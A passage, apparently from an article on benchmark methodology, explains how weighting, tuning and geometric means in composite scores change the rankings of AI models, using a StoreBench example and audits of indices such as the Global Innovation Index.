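| Equal correlation ratios | 0.270, 0.270, 0.459 | 0.27, 0.27, 0.46 | 0.46, 0.46, 0.46 |

(Each cell lists helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in that order.)

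The choice of measure can change which model ranks higher. Suppose two models are equally helpful, but one leads by 1.5 standard deviations on honesty and trails by one on harmlessness. With equal effective weights, one standard deviation of harmlessness is worth 1.30 of honesty, so the more honest model wins. With equal correlation ratios, one standard deviation of harmlessness is worth 1.70 of honesty, so the more honest model loses. An evaluator who says "all three criteria count equally" has to name the measure, because the phrase could describe either ranking.

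### Tuned weights depend on the models

Tuning the weights to a set of models has the same drawback as z-scores, because the exchange rates depend on which models are in the set. In StoreBench, a reliability point is worth 0.29 business points under the published weights. Tuning the effective weights of business and reliability to a ratio of 7 to 2 raises this to 0.53. If the evaluator then removed Muse Spark 1.2, the weakest of the seven models, and tuned the weights again, the rate would be 0.61, even though nobody's view of how to run a store had changed.

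In the three-criterion example, the rates of 1.30 and 1.70 come entirely from the correlation between helpfulness and honesty. If new models reduced that correlation to zero, both rates would fall to 1.

Tuning is most harmful when a criterion is saturated. Suppose StoreBench's continuity scores had a standard deviation of 0.005 and were uncorrelated with the other two. Effective weights of 70%, 20% and 10% would then require a nominal weight of about 87% for continuity. One continuity point would count as much as 10 business points, about 70 times as much as under the published weights, even though the tiny differences between the models' continuity scores might be mostly noise.

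The alternative is to fix the exchange rates and publish the effective weights. StoreBench would keep its weights and report that business accounts for 87% of the variance, reliability for 13% and continuity for none. Readers would learn that the agents currently listed don't differ on continuity. An agent that failed on it would still lose 0.1 points. The exchange rates would stay the same even when a change in the models changes the effective weights.

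Fixed exchange rates between criteria can't guarantee that a criterion accounts for a particular share of the variance in the combined score. Score makers who have promised a particular share have to withdraw the promise or keep adjusting the weights. For AI leaderboards, withdrawing the promise seems better, because the set of models changes quickly and developers need to know how much an improvement is worth.

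Tuning is easier to defend when the compared units hardly change. The Global Innovation Index ranks 139 economies, only six more than the year before. Since 2012, its makers have used weights of 0.5 or 1 as "scaling coefficients", so that the indicators in each group explain similar amounts of variance. Using only two values keeps the weights from following every small change in the data, but it also leaves some imbalance. *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* (Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of the 78 indicators, net inflows of foreign investment and growth in labor productivity, explained less than 9% of the variance in their own groups.

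### When criteria conflict

The same audit found that one indicator, the "youth demographic dividend", works against the rest of the index. It favors countries with young populations and has a correlation of −0.76 with the overall index. Squaring this gives 58% of the variance, so the indicator would pass a 9% test that ignored the sign. Lagüera González and colleagues warn that such negative correlations make the ranking more sensitive to the weights. But they also see the indicator as a sign of future potential, particularly in Africa, and suggest that the index's makers consider keeping it as context.

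Other auditors have gone further and directed readers to the separate scores. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre audited the Sustainable Society Index before its 2012 edition, *SSI 2012* (2012). Across 151 countries, environmental wellbeing tended to be lower where human wellbeing was higher, and the auditors recommended more emphasis on the three dimensions of wellbeing than on the overall score. Auditors of an index of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals reached a similar conclusion, according to the Sustainable Development Report's *Behind the numbers*. Countries that did badly on responsible consumption and climate action often did well on the other goals, so the auditors wanted readers to look at the individual goals alongside the total. Paruolo and colleagues suggest not combining criteria that involve important trade-offs.

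This advice applies to models A to D, whose helpfulness and harmlessness scores have a correlation of −0.99. Two models with nearly the same total could behave very differently, and separate scores would show it. Still, the advice would remove the composite where it is most useful. When criteria conflict, a buyer still has to choose one model, and separate scores leave them to decide how much of one criterion to trade for another. A combined score is unnecessary when all criteria rank the models in the same order, since any positive weights would produce that order.

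A good compromise is to publish the separate scores and the exchange rates at which the order changes. For example, model A ranks above model C if a harmlessness point is worth less than 6.67 helpfulness points, and below it if a harmlessness point is worth more. Buyers can use this without accepting anyone else's weights.

### What a geometric mean changes

The Sustainable Society Index kept an overall score in 2012 but replaced the arithmetic mean with a geometric mean, because its makers did not want high scores to compensate for low ones. A weighted geometric mean multiplies the scores together, each raised to the power of its weight:

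$$G = x_1^{w_1} \times x_2^{w_2} \times \dots \times x_k^{w_k}$$

When a score multiplies criteria together, each raised to the power of its weight, changing a criterion's scale doesn't change the ranking, just as with an unweighted product of rewards. Multiplying criterion $i$ by a positive constant $m$ multiplies every total by $m^{w_i}$, so the ranking is the same whether or not the evaluator divides harmlessness by its range.

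Moving a criterion's zero point can change the models' ranking in a weighted product, though it never does in a weighted sum. The next table shows the results for models A to D with weights of one half. In each row, the evaluator subtracts the stated zero points from the raw scores before multiplying.

| Zero for helpfulness | Zero for harmlessness | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
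| 0 | 0 | 86.7 | 81.5 | 76.3 | 70.0 | A, B, C, D |
| 0 | 90 | 17.9 | 18.7 | 20.5 | 20.0 | C, D, B, A |
| 40 | 90 | 12.6 | 12.2 | 11.8 | 8.9 | A, B, C, D |

The zero points matter because they determine the exchange rate. For small changes, the number of points on criterion $j$ that make up for one lost point on criterion $i$ is

$$t = \frac{w_i\,x_j}{w_j\,x_i}$$

The number of helpfulness points equivalent to one harmlessness point depends on the model's own scores. With both lower anchors at 0, losing one harmlessness point lowers the combined score as much as losing 80/94 = 0.85 helpfulness points for model A and 50/98 = 0.51 for model D. With the lower anchor for harmlessness at 90, the equivalents are 80/4 = 20 and 50/8 = 6.25. An evaluator who uses fixed anchors therefore has to choose the lower anchor carefully, but the upper anchor doesn't affect the order of the models.

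A geometric mean also still allows a high score on one criterion to compensate for a low score on the other. With equal weights, doubling a model's helpfulness score offsets halving its harmlessness score. Only a score of exactly zero can't be offset, and min-max scaling over the observed scores gives a zero to the worst model on each criterion. Models A and D are each the worst on one criterion and the best on the other, so both would get a total of zero. If the zero point for harmlessness were set at 90, model E would have no geometric mean, because its harmlessness score would be −30 and the product of its two scores would be negative, with no real square root.
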